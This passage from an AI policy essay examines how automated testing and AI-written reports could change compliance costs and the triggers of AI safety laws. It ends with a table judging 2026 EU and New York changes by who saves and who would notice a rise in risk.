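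The accuracy condition is a serious weakness of the trigger. To be 95% confident that a test misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, someone would have to try it on about 300 of them without a miss. Far fewer than 300 models are known to be able to help a novice make a pathogen, and having that many would be dangerous. The Secretary would have to rely on indirect evidence or wait indefinitely. Even an accurate test would raise many false alarms. If 10 models in 1,000 were dangerous, it would flag about 10 dangerous models and 10 harmless ones, so someone would still have to examine every flagged model.

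O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that the danger might arrive before the tool, in which case the law would start too late. They also note that somebody could use an automated test for pathogen skills to train a model in those skills. The companies best able to build the tool are also the AI developers that the law would bind, and a developer could keep the duty from starting by charging $10,001 for the tool. A final date would help, so that the duty began when the tool was ready or after, say, two years, whichever came first. The AI Omnibus uses fixed dates for its delay, which at least lets companies plan.

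### Costs that automation leaves

Automation would reduce some costs much more than others. If AI cut documentation costs by 90% and in-house testing costs by half, the bill for a 10^25 model would fall from €981,000 to about €416,000, on The Future Society's figures. But if the law required a four-week wait, automation would not reduce the €77 million lost to that delay in the invented example. O'Keefe and Frazier make the same point about a possible six-month wait before a developer could distribute its strongest model. They also exclude physical security, and testing that depends on people trying to trick a model, from the costs that automation could cut.

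Disclosure can still harm a company when an AI writes the report, because rivals can learn from any details about how the company trains its models. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that a regulator's own AI could answer a company's questions and keep the confidential details from human officials unless a dispute arose. This might encourage companies to ask for advice earlier, but it wouldn't help with reports that the law requires them to publish.

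The output may also contain errors that someone has to find. A developer that uses its own model to assess the next one relies on a system that might have the same faults. If a false statement in a safety report can lead to a fine, the company will want a person to read the report before signing it, and that person's time becomes the main cost.

If AI makes reports cheaper to write, a regulator's job could get harder. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 was 186 pages long. If a company can produce 1,000 pages for the same money, it has less reason to keep its report short, and regulators can more easily miss a weak result. O'Keefe and Frazier expect regulators to use AI too, which would help them read the reports but not decide how much risk is acceptable. Lawmakers could also set a page limit, which would cost very little and require no new technology.

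The trade-off between safety and cost will therefore probably weaken for duties that consist mainly of documents and routine tests. It will weaken much less for duties that involve waiting periods, confidential information or judgement, which may account for most of the cost to the largest developers.

### Four questions for a proposed simplification

Anyone who proposes to simplify a rule should say which duty changes, whose costs fall, which risk the law will control less well, and who will notice if that risk gets worse. Knowing who will notice matters most when the other answers are uncertain, because lawmakers can reverse a mistake only if they learn about it. If nobody would notice, that is a good reason to keep the duty, or to require a cheap report that would show what happened after the change. The answers below cover changes that lawmakers made in 2026.

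| Change | Which duty changes? | Who saves? | Which risk is less controlled? | Who will notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU delay for high-risk systems | The start date of nearly all of them | Providers and users of these systems, though mostly time | Unfair or unsafe decisions for another 12 or 16 months | The people affected, if they know that AI was involved |
| EU documentation form for mid-sized firms | The amount of technical detail | Firms with fewer than 750 employees | Faults that fuller documents would have revealed | Certifiers, where the product needs one |
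| EU transfer of machinery to its own law | Which law contains the AI duties | Machine makers | Workplace accidents, if the Commission copies the duties incompletely | Unions, by comparing the two texts before 2028 |
| EU single supervisor | Who enforces the rules | Developers with several products | Breaches that a busy AI Office doesn't pursue | National authorities, which can ask the Office to act and must get an answer within four months |
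| New York's removal of distilled models | Whether the law covers them | Developers of small, capable models | Misuse of those models | Probably nobody in the state government, since no report is due |
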